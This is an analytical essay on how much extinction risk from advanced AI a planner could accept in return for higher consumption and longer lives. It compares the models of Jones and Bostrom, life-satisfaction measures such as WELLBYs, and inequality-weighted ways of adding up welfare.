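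Chevalier mainly objects that Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Governments may not value it that way, so she looks for evidence in their spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, the United States spent up to $3 billion on a program that lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that comes to about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the risk arrives.

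If society valued lives at a tenth of the usual figure, v would be 0.6 and the cutoff for the tenfold project at γ = 2 would rise from 13 to 60 percent. The zero point would also rise, to $25,000 a year. Most of the world's people consume less than that, and it would be absurd to conclude that their lives are not worth living.

The asteroid budget is better evidence about politics than about the value of life. A government that buys protection for $750,000 a life values a life at least that highly, but it might have paid more. Chevalier has to assume that further spending would have been equally effective. She also suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries can benefit from others' spending without contributing. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

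Free-riding would be an even greater problem with AI, because safety research in one country protects people everywhere, and a country that holds back loses growth. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for the United States alone may be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

Many people would object to adding up individual deaths for the opposite reason, because they think extinction is worse than the sum. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they described a future much better than the present. A VSL cannot include this loss, since it measures what people pay to protect themselves. If extinction is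 twice as bad as the deaths alone, the cutoff for the tenfold project at γ = 2 falls from 13 to 7 percent.

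## Longer lives as a benefit in the same unit as the risk

The cutoffs so far apply to an AI that makes people richer but does not change how long they live. Jones argues that an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In his model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than higher consumption does.

With γ = 2 and v = 6, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. The ceiling limits only the utility of a single year, so each extra year of life at today's standard of living adds another 6.

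Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change how long people can expect to live. Suppose AI lowers ordinary mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year but adds a permanent extinction hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Each person's chance of surviving to any given date would not change.

Now suppose that the project in the running example also doubles the number of years everyone has left, and that the planner counts every year equally. At γ = 2, the cutoff is

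p* = 1 − 6/(2 × 6.9) = 57 percent

| Risk cutoff | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold consumption | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Twice as many years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 64% | 57% | 54% |

If the only benefit is doubling the years people have left, the cutoff is 50 percent for any γ and any value of a life-year, since both cancel out. For someone with 40 years left and γ = 2, even one extra year raises the cutoff from 13 to 15 percent, which is more than going from tenfold to infinite consumption would add.

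### When AI halves mortality

In Jones's model, the chance of dying each year is the same at every age. At 1 percent a year, life expectancy is 100 years, and at 0.5 percent it is 200. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that a constant chance of death works like a discount rate, because people have less reason to care about years they may not live to see.

| Risk cutoff | Mortality stays at 1% | Mortality falls to 0.5% |
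|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ of 2 or 3, most of the cutoff comes from lower mortality. This reduces the planner's effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That increase alone justifies a 25 percent risk. Doubling life expectancy justifies less than a 50 percent risk here because many of the extra years are far in the future, and the planner discounts them more heavily.

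Giving the future more weight normally makes a planner more cautious, because extinction then destroys more. Jones finds this when mortality stays the same. Lowering the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. This is because halving mortality lowers the effective rate further, from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, and a constant stream of utility is worth 11 times as much at the lower rate.

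Much of that elevenfold gain comes from additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a population that lives longer also has more children. For example, his numbers are consistent with a planner who has no pure time preference and a population in which annual births equal 0.45 percent of the total. That population shrinks by 0.55 percent a year without AI and by 0.05 percent with it.

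Jones therefore considers a different case, where the same number of people are born every year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner does not discount. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population and total welfare, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. He takes this as evidence that the assumption about births is unimportant. Without that assumption, the maximum acceptable risk is still large, but no longer above 90 percent.

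### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the years that people now alive can expect to live, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it is also dangerous for people now alive.

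The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let doctors keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, and the cutoff is

p* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. At γ = 2, greater wealth alone could raise utility by at most a sixth, so most of that improvement would have to come from better health or other changes.

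Most of the paper concerns when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Bostrom sets mortality at m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. His solution implies that people should wait as long as

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

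If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, they should launch when it reaches 19 percent. If the risk falls by half each year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at 69 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Here are Bostrom's best delays when the risk falls by 10 percent a year:

| Risk if launched today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
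|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors a longer wait because most of the benefit is centuries away. It also lowers the cutoff from 97 to 44 percent when the choice is between launching now and never launching. A better quality of life after launch favors launching earlier. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favors an earlier launch, because each year of delay postpones the better life.

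If the risk is 5 percent, the median AI researcher's estimate, launching immediately is best in all four of the model's cases. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delay would range from zero to 7.5 months across the cases.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent for the following year, then much more slowly. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent. He calls the strategy of developing the system quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

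These dates depend heavily on what people care about besides their own lifespans. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the case with a 20 percent starting risk and no discounting, and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The best delay then rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent.

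The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and concluded that people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### Whether AI would add that many years

An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If AI halved that risk at every age, a 68-year-old would face the risk that a 60-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Life expectancy would double only if the risk of death were the same at every age. For someone with 40 years left, eight more years give the tenfold project a cutoff of 28 percent at γ = 2, compared with 57 percent if the remaining years double. Doubling them would require treatments that slow aging, and Bostrom's 1,400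 years would require stopping it. Neither he nor Jones estimates how likely AI is to slow or stop aging.

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new medicines have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face the same delays, but in his model mortality falls on the day the superintelligence is launched. At his mortality rate, if mortality fell 20 years later, 39 percent of the people alive at the launch would already have died of ordinary causes. This delay would lower the cutoff from 44 to 21 percent with a 3 percent discount rate, but the cutoff would still be 95 percent if all years counted equally.

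The benefits would also differ between people. A treatment that adds 20 years justifies a risk of up to 67 percent for someone with 10 years left, but only 25 percent for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, the poor because they have less to lose. But poor people may also be the last to get an expensive treatment. In the running example, someone who becomes ten times richer but gets no extra years has a cutoff of 13 percent at γ = 2, compared with 57 percent for someone who also gets the extra years. If half the population gets the treatment, the cutoff for the population as a whole is 42 percent.

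A planner should credit the dangerous project only with medicine that people would not get otherwise. If slower research or narrower AI were certain to double people's remaining years without the risk, W₀ would double along with W₁, and the cutoff would return to 13 percent. If the safer route had a 50 percent chance of doing so, the cutoff would be 35 percent.

Bostrom accepts this point. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objects that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough. Bostrom tells another reader that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and considers this another reason to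 pause late in development, if at all. A commenter on the post *The costs of caution* suggests using drugs or other biotechnology to make people more intelligent, but acknowledges that this would take much longer.

The missing probability can move the cutoff for the running example anywhere between 13 and 57 percent. It is hard to estimate because nobody knows whether an AI could work out how to slow aging without the general abilities that would make it dangerous.

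### A year at 150

All these calculations need a value for years that nobody has ever lived. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. A planner who counts every year equally would be indifferent to the toss.

He therefore also tries a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes them worth about 1.7 times as much, and the cutoff for that benefit alone falls from 50 to 40 percent. For 1,400 years, it falls only from 97 to 93 percent. But no one can check whether a curve that describes ordinary lifespans also describes lifespans of several centuries.

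Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and later years add little, in which case extending lives well past 70 would barely raise the cutoff. He replies that people may think this because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which the treatments might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, who were asked how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it is a weaker guide to what they would risk for another century.

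Surveys suggest that people would accept far less risk than these models justify. Bostrom's formula justifies a 33 percent risk for 20 more years of life, but half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would refuse even a 1 percent risk for those years and a solution to climate change. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk in order to live to 1,000, and that they care about more than their own well-being. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Replying to a similar criticism on the forum, Bostrom says he does not endorse counting only the interests of existing people, but that doing so may be part of a more plausible view.

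## Measures of well-being beyond income

The calculations so far measure well-being by how much people consume and how long they live. AI could also change whether people have work, companionship and a say in how they are governed. Economists and statisticians include these in three main ways. They combine several statistics into an index, convert leisure and health into an equivalent amount of consumption, or ask people how satisfied they are with their lives.

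### Composite indices

The United Nations Development Programme has published the best-known index, the Human Development Index (HDI), since 1990. It gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for health (H), education (E) and income (I), and takes the cube root of their product:

HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

- H = (life expectancy − 20)/65
- E = the average of (adults' years of schooling)/15 and (the years a child can expect)/18
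- I = log(income/100)/log(750)

Income here is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. Scores are capped at 1, which a country reaches for health at a life expectancy of 85 and for income at $75,000.

These limits exclude most of the benefits AI might bring. In a country with an income of $7,500 per person, a tenfold rise lifts the income score from 0.65 to 1 and the HDI by 15 percent. US income is already close to $75,000, so the same rise would barely change the American score, and living to 150 instead of 85 would not raise it either. A planner using the HDI would therefore accept up to a 13 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in income in the first country, and almost none in the US. This calculation relies on treating an HDI of zero as equivalent to death, although a country with an income of $100 per person would also score zero.

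The Better Life Index, published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers 11 topics, including jobs, community, civic engagement and life satisfaction. Visitors to its website choose how much weight each topic gets. Each country's score on a statistic depends on where it falls between the worst and best performers. If AI multiplied incomes by ten everywhere, the lowest and highest incomes would rise too, and every country would keep its old income score. The index can therefore rank countries but can't show whether all of them have become better off.

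Inclusive wealth measures the assets a country can draw on in the future. The UN Environment Programme adds up the value of produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as education, and natural capital such as forests and farmland. If the total per person falls, people are using up what later generations will need. Statisticians value education largely by the wages it brings, so if AI replaced most workers, measured human capital would collapse even as data centers added to produced capital. The collapse would be a useful warning that people had lost their economic role, but it wouldn't measure how well they lived without it.

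UN member states agreed in the 2024 Pact for the Future to develop measures that complement GDP. In 2025, the Secretary-General appointed an expert group, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend a small set of indicators that any country could use. Britain's Office for National Statistics already publishes such a set. Its September 2026 release, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, showed that GDP per head was rising, but so was the share of young people without work, education or training. Only about one person in four trusted the government. A list of separate indicators avoids the need to choose weights, but a planner needs weights to calculate a risk cutoff.

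### Leisure and lifespan in units of consumption

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, take their weights from a utility function. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in a given country, and ask what share of US consumption would make that person equally well off living as a random American. In the simplest version of their model, this share, λ, is given by

log λ = log(c/c_US) + [h(ℓ) − h(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²) + u × (e − e_US)/e_US

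Here c is average consumption, h(ℓ) is the utility of leisure, σ² measures how unequal consumption is, e is life expectancy and u is the utility of a year of life in the country. Longevity has a large effect on λ through the last term. If u is 6 and people live 2 percent longer than Americans, log λ rises by 0.12, equivalent to about 13 percent more consumption.

The best-known example is France, where consumption per person is 66 percent of the American level, according to an earlier draft, *Welfare Across Countries and Time*. Longer lives, lower inequality and more leisure each add roughly 10 percentage points, which brings French welfare to 94 percent. In poorer countries, welfare is often lower than income suggests because lives are shorter and inequality is higher, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*.

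To find the cutoff, a planner has to average the utility underlying λ rather than λ itself. Because λ expresses welfare in dollars of consumption, it doesn't reflect that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. If consumption rises tenfold and nothing else changes, λ also rises tenfold, and putting it into the cutoff formula gives 90 percent, the same as for consumption. Jones and Klenow use log c for the utility of consumption, so γ is 1 and the cutoff at v = 6 is 28 percent.

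### Points of life satisfaction

Surveys measure well-being more directly. The ONS asks people how satisfied they are with their lives "nowadays", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year) is a one-point change on this scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates.

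The lower estimate of the value of one point of life satisfaction starts from £70,158, the value that British officials give to a year of life in full health when they appraise policies. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is therefore worth 7 points, which makes each point worth £10,023. The higher estimate uses the effect of income on life satisfaction. Satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of log income, or each time income is multiplied by 2.7. At average earnings of £30,673, one point is therefore worth 30,673/1.96 = £15,649.

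With this price of £13,000 per point per year, officials can value things that nobody sells. Unemployed people in Britain rate their lives 0.46 points lower than people with jobs, on top of the effect of lost pay, so this additional harm is valued at £5,980 per person for each year of unemployment. The price works badly for large changes. A gain of three points would be worth £39,000 a year, more than the average person earns. For changes above about half a point, HM Treasury suggests also trying a formula that allows for an extra pound mattering less to people who have more money, which gives £24,000 for the same three-point gain.

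The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book (2026)*, kept WELLBYs. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts the current value of one WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the Treasury would update the wellbeing guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, did not promise to, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

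### Whether growth makes people more satisfied

To predict satisfaction after an AI boom, a planner needs to know how satisfaction responds to income. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that people in richer countries were happier, but that countries did not become happier in the long run as their economies grew. According to O'Connor's memoir of him, *Richard A. Easterlin* (2026), a colleague named this the Easterlin Paradox five years later.

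The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them. A raise makes one person happier, but if everybody gets the same raise, nobody moves ahead of anyone else. This matters for AI because the project in the running example makes everyone richer at once.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, the economist who wrote the airbag essay, dispute the paradox. Their paper *Economic Growth and Subjective Wellbeing* used data from many more countries over several decades and found a clear link between GDP per head and average well-being. Their 2013 paper, *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no income above which more money stops helping, either between countries or within them. Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so doubling income helps rich and poor people about equally.

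Both sides of the debate over the Easterlin paradox accept that people in richer countries are more satisfied at any given time, but they disagree about whether satisfaction rises with GDP over decades. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, Wolfers rejects the claim that the two rise together only in the short run. Easterlin replied that his critics had mixed short-term and long-term growth rates. Satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterward, so including short periods can produce a link even if there is no long-run trend. Easterlin and O'Connor repeat this argument in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022), and an August 2026 paper by O'Connor again finds no meaningful long-run link.

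Recent figures from two rich countries give Easterlin some support. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Stevenson herself reports that the share of Americans who are "very happy" has fallen since the early 1990s, although incomes have grown. In Britain, ONS figures from February 2026 show that GDP per head had risen above its pandemic low while life satisfaction was still below its earlier peak. Stevenson attributes the American decline partly to growth that went mostly to the rich and partly to loneliness. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020. If she is right, income still raises well-being, but other changes have hidden its effect. AI could bring the same changes, so a planner can't assume they won't offset the gains from higher income.

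Researchers have also disputed whether people's moment-to-moment happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 survey responses and reported that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that it kept rising. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected 1.7 million reports of how they felt at that moment. Well-being rose with log income at nearly the same rate up to $80,000 (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110).

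Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that both had been partly right. At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose by 1.90 points out of 100 for each unit of log income up to $100,000, but by only 0.34 points above that. The slope hardly changed in the middle of the happiness distribution, and it became steeper among the happiest people. The older survey had missed this because most people answered its yes-or-no questions positively, so it could detect misery but not degrees of happiness.

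The effect is small at every income level. Median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the older survey, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object that comparing richer and poorer people doesn't show what would happen if someone's income rose. Cheerful people may earn more, for example, or good health may improve both mood and pay. The same problem affects most comparisons between countries.

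### A ceiling at ten

Since nobody can score above 10, the scale limits the benefits of any project, just as utility does when γ is above 1. Suppose everyone rates their life at 7 today and the AI project makes everyone completely satisfied for good. If the zero point is 0, the cutoff is

p* = 1 − 7/10 = 30 percent

If the zero point is 2, as a small British survey found, present lives are worth 5 points and perfect ones 8, so the cutoff is 1 − 5/8 = 37.5 percent. The cutoff rises with the zero point, because people have less to lose, and falls as the starting level rises. The average Briton rates life at 7.51, according to the World Wellbeing Movement (2026), so with a zero point of 0 the cutoff would be 25 percent.

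With v = 6, a planner who counts utility from consumption would reach the same 30 percent limit at a γ of about 1.4. As in Jones's model, the limit does not apply to gains from longer lives.

A tenfold rise in consumption would probably not make everyone completely satisfied. It adds 2.3 units of log income, if income and consumption rise together, so the gain in satisfaction is 2.3 times the slope:

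| Source of the slope | Points per unit of log income | Gain from a tenfold rise | Cutoff, zero point 0 | Cutoff, zero point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterlin's long-run trend | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Momentary happiness in the US | 0.18 | 0.4 | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Typical comparison between countries | 0.75 | 1.7 | 20% | 26% |
| UK Treasury guidance | 1.96 | 3 (limited by the scale) | 30% | 37.5% |

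At the Treasury's slope, satisfaction would reach the scale's maximum of 10 once income had risen 4.6-fold, and a tenfold rise would take it to 11.5. The slope must therefore fall at some income level, but the data don't show which.

The American slope is a tenth of the British one partly because moment-to-moment feelings follow income less closely than overall satisfaction does. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation with log income was 0.09 for feelings and 0.17 for satisfaction. That difference could explain a factor of about two, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

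The slope also implies a value of a life-year, v, which is satisfaction above the zero point divided by the slope. With a zero point of 1, v is about 3 at the Treasury's slope, 8 at the slope between countries and 34 at the slope for momentary happiness. Jones's figure of 6, which comes from spending on safety, lies between the first two. The gap between 6 and 34 is some reason to distrust the slope for momentary happiness as a guide to what people would risk for money, though people may also be wrong about how much happier money will make them.

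### Rich, healthy and without power

Suppose AI takes over all paid work and every important decision. It gives people ten times what they consume today and keeps them healthy, but they can never get their jobs or political power back. Many researchers call this an existential catastrophe, but most of the measures above would record an improvement.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| GDP | At least a tenfold rise |
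| Consumption | A tenfold rise |
| Jones and Klenow's λ | More than a tenfold rise, because working hours become leisure |
| HDI | Large gains in poor countries, small ones in rich countries |
| Life satisfaction | Anything from no change to a large rise |
| Capabilities | Better health and living standards, but a loss of work and political control |

GDP would rise even if people became much poorer, because a fully automated economy "doesn't need us", as *The economics of transformative AI* warns.

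The estimate for life satisfaction depends on how steeply satisfaction is assumed to rise with income. With the slope between countries, a tenfold rise in income takes people from 7 to 8.7, and losing their jobs takes them back to 8.3. With the slope for momentary happiness, the loss of work slightly outweighs the gain in income, and they end at 6.95. The loss of 0.46 points for unemployment comes from a society where most adults have jobs, and it might be smaller if nobody worked and being jobless carried no shame. This figure also excludes the loss of political power, although HM Treasury lists being able to influence decisions among the things that matter for well-being.

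Wealth may add less to people's happiness if they lack power. Killingsworth asked people how much they felt in control of their lives, and their answers accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness. If money helps mostly by giving people control, wealth handed out by an AI that nobody can influence might bring only about a quarter of the usual gain in happiness. The evidence is indirect, because people can feel in control of their daily lives without having any say in politics, and being happier may make people feel more in control.

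The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen proposed judging lives by capabilities, or what people are able to do and be. In his example, someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part in political choices and seeking work on equal terms with others. By this standard, people who can never regain power have lost something even if they are content. The HDI grew out of Sen's ideas, but it doesn't measure work or political freedom.

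The choice of measure decides whether disempowerment counts as a risk at all. Suppose that success would bring people to 8.7 with their jobs and rights intact, while failure would leave them rich and powerless at 8.3. Both are better than 7, so a planner who counts satisfaction would go ahead even if failure were certain. If the planner instead judged the powerless life to be worth only 4, because of the capabilities it lacks, the highest acceptable chance of failure would be

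(8.7 − 7)/(8.7 − 4) = 37 percent (using unrounded figures)

The 4 is a moral judgment that no survey can provide. Capability measures show that something is missing, but they don't include an agreed value for it.

Stevenson's two main fears about a world with AGI are that the gains will reach most people very late and that people will lose their sense of purpose, which income does little to provide. Neither fear is about a shortage of output. The first has a precedent in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per person grew while wages hardly rose. A typical worker born at the start of the boom stopped working before benefiting from it.

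To address the second fear, she uses a survey of 132 nations that asked people whether their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, mainly because they were more religious. In Japanese data, *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, is only weakly linked to income and more strongly linked to volunteering and community life. A planner who measured purpose instead of satisfaction would therefore expect little or no benefit from a tenfold rise in consumption.

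Stevenson doesn't think people need paid work to have a purpose. She describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the need for housework in the 20th century. At first, standards rose and women kept cleaning. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, and many felt the work had lost its point. Women then moved into education, public life and paid jobs. Stevenson hopes people will similarly build new identities in response to AI, as parents, neighbors, volunteers or artists, if society respects these roles enough.

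Her history also describes groups that improved their position because they could still organize and because employers needed their work. British workers pressed for and won laws that limited child labor, such as the Factory Act of 1833, and women campaigned for rights they had been denied. People who had permanently lost their jobs and political power would have neither advantage, so her examples are more reassuring about unemployment than about the loss of control.

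### Objections to the measures

The weights in composite indices are hard to defend. The HDI's formula values a year of life far more in rich countries than in poor ones, even though the index appears to treat health and income equally. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 79, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $5,600 of annual income. In a country with an income of $1,500 and a life expectancy of 60, the equivalent is about $100. Jones and Klenow's weights at least come from evidence about what people value. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* cautions that their results depend on the model, though they hold up under several other assumptions.

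Life satisfaction avoids explicit weights, but people may adapt to bad conditions. Sen objected that people deprived for a long time often learn to expect little and then report being content. Someone born a century after an AI takeover might never miss political power. But people do not adapt to everything. HM Treasury finds that people's satisfaction stays low for as long as they are unemployed, so surveys can detect some lasting harms. An AI that controlled what people read and heard would be a harder problem, because it could raise the satisfaction they report without improving anything else in their lives.

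People may also use the scale differently as their circumstances change. If someone who once owned a bicycle now owns a car and still answers 7, they may be no better off, or they may have raised their idea of what a 7 requires. In the second case, Easterlin's flat trends would hide real progress. Researchers can check for this by asking people in different places or years to rate the same imaginary life, but this check works less well for a future nobody has experienced. Respondents who have never imagined a healthy life of 300 years can't have left room for it at the top of the scale, so the 30 percent limit may come more from the questionnaire than from a limit on well-being.

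Finally, average life satisfaction leaves out the dead. Suppose half the population rates life at 8 and half at 6, and a catastrophe kills everyone in the second group. The average rises from 7 to 8. Adding up WELLBYs corrects this: with a zero point of 0, the total falls by 43 percent. But the total depends on the zero point, and there is very little evidence for where to set it. With a zero point of 2, the death of someone who rates their life at 1 would count as a gain. The Treasury chose 1 over 2 partly because far more people give answers of 2 or below than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, because people may stay alive for their families or because they expect life to improve.

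## Whose welfare is added up

Utility and life satisfaction describe one person at a time, so a planner has to combine the figures for billions of people. The simplest ways are to add them up or take their average. Totals and averages rank policies identically if the population stays the same, but they can rank them differently when a policy changes how many people live. A third option is a weighted sum, which counts some people's gains more than others'.

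Adding up dollars also weights people's utility unequally. At γ = 2, a dollar does four times as much good for someone with half the average consumption as for someone with average consumption. Counting all dollars equally therefore gives the poorer person's utility a quarter of the weight.

### When one fifth of people get everything

In the running example so far, everyone becomes ten times richer. Suppose instead that everyone starts at the US average of $40,000, one fifth of people become 46 times richer, and the rest gain nothing. Average consumption still rises tenfold, since 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 1 = 10. A planner who counts GDP or total consumption values the two projects equally and accepts a 90 percent risk for either.

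With γ = 2 and v = 6, the winners' utility rises from 6 to 6.98 and everyone else's stays at 6. The average is 6.196, so

p* = 1 − 6/6.196 = 3.2 percent

compared with 13 percent when everyone gains. The cutoff falls from 28 to 11 percent at γ = 1, and from 7.6 to 1.6 percent at γ = 3. The winners are so close to the ceiling that most of their extra consumption does them little good, while the risk falls on everybody.

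Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, expressed losses of this kind in money. His "equally distributed equivalent" is the income per head that, if everyone had the same, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. For consumption, the formula is

c_EDE = [(1/N) Σ cᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

where cᵢ is the consumption of person i and ε is inequality aversion. At ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as ε rises the result moves toward the consumption of the poorest person. (At ε = 1 it becomes the geometric mean.) The unequal project raises average consumption tenfold, but the equivalent rises only 2.15-fold at ε = 1 and by 24 percent at ε = 2. If ε equals γ, a planner who uses this equivalent gets the same cutoff as one who adds up utilities.

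So far, inequality matters only because a dollar does less good for a rich person. Under the priority view, a gain in utility itself also counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off:

W = Σ g(uᵢ)

Here g rises with utility, but more and more slowly. If g is the square root, raising one person's utility from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising another's from 4 to 9. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) applies such a rule to climate policy and also discusses populations that vary in size. Extinction would remove all inequality, but the priority view does not imply that this would be good in any way, because it does not value equality for its own sake.

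| Risk cutoff at γ = 2, v = 6 | Everyone gains tenfold | One fifth gain 46-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption or GDP | 90% | 90% |
| Utility of average consumption | 13% | 13% |
| Sum of utilities | 13% | 3.2% |
| Priority view, with g as the square root | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 13% | 0% |

The priority view lowers the cutoff even when everyone gains equally, because it gives extra weight to the fall in utility from 6 to 0 at death. A serious objection is that, at a risk of 10 percent, the planner rejects the equal project even though it raises everyone's expected utility from 6 to 6.21. The planner can avoid this by calculating each person's expected utility before applying g, which gives cutoffs of 13 and 3.1 percent. But the extra weight then goes to people with poor prospects rather than to those who end up badly off.

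### Who takes the risk and who gets the gain

In the unequal project, four out of five people face the same chance of death as the winners and get nothing in return. Their cutoff is zero, while the winners' is 14 percent. A majority would therefore have reason to refuse the project however small the risk.

Sharing the gains would change that. Success would have to raise the consumption of the other four fifths by 46 percent to make a 5 percent risk worthwhile for them. The winners could pay for this with 4 percent of their own consumption and would still want the project to go ahead. But once they were rich, there might be no one to make them pay, especially if AI had also made them powerful.

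A fall in labor's share of income could divide people in a similar way. Labor income equals the labor share times GDP. If the share falls from 60 to 45 percent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labor income rises only if GDP grows by more than

0.60/0.45 − 1 = 33 percent

GDP in that scenario is 32 percent higher than without AI, but Korinek and colleagues find that total labor income hardly changes, while capital income is 81 percent higher. If each person's consumption rises permanently in line with their income, then for people who start at average consumption with γ = 2, the cutoff is about 0.1 percent for someone who lives on wages and 7 percent for someone who lives on capital income. The 7 percent figure is somewhat too high because people have to save to build the new capital. If everyone shared the extra GDP equally, the cutoff would be 3.9 percent.

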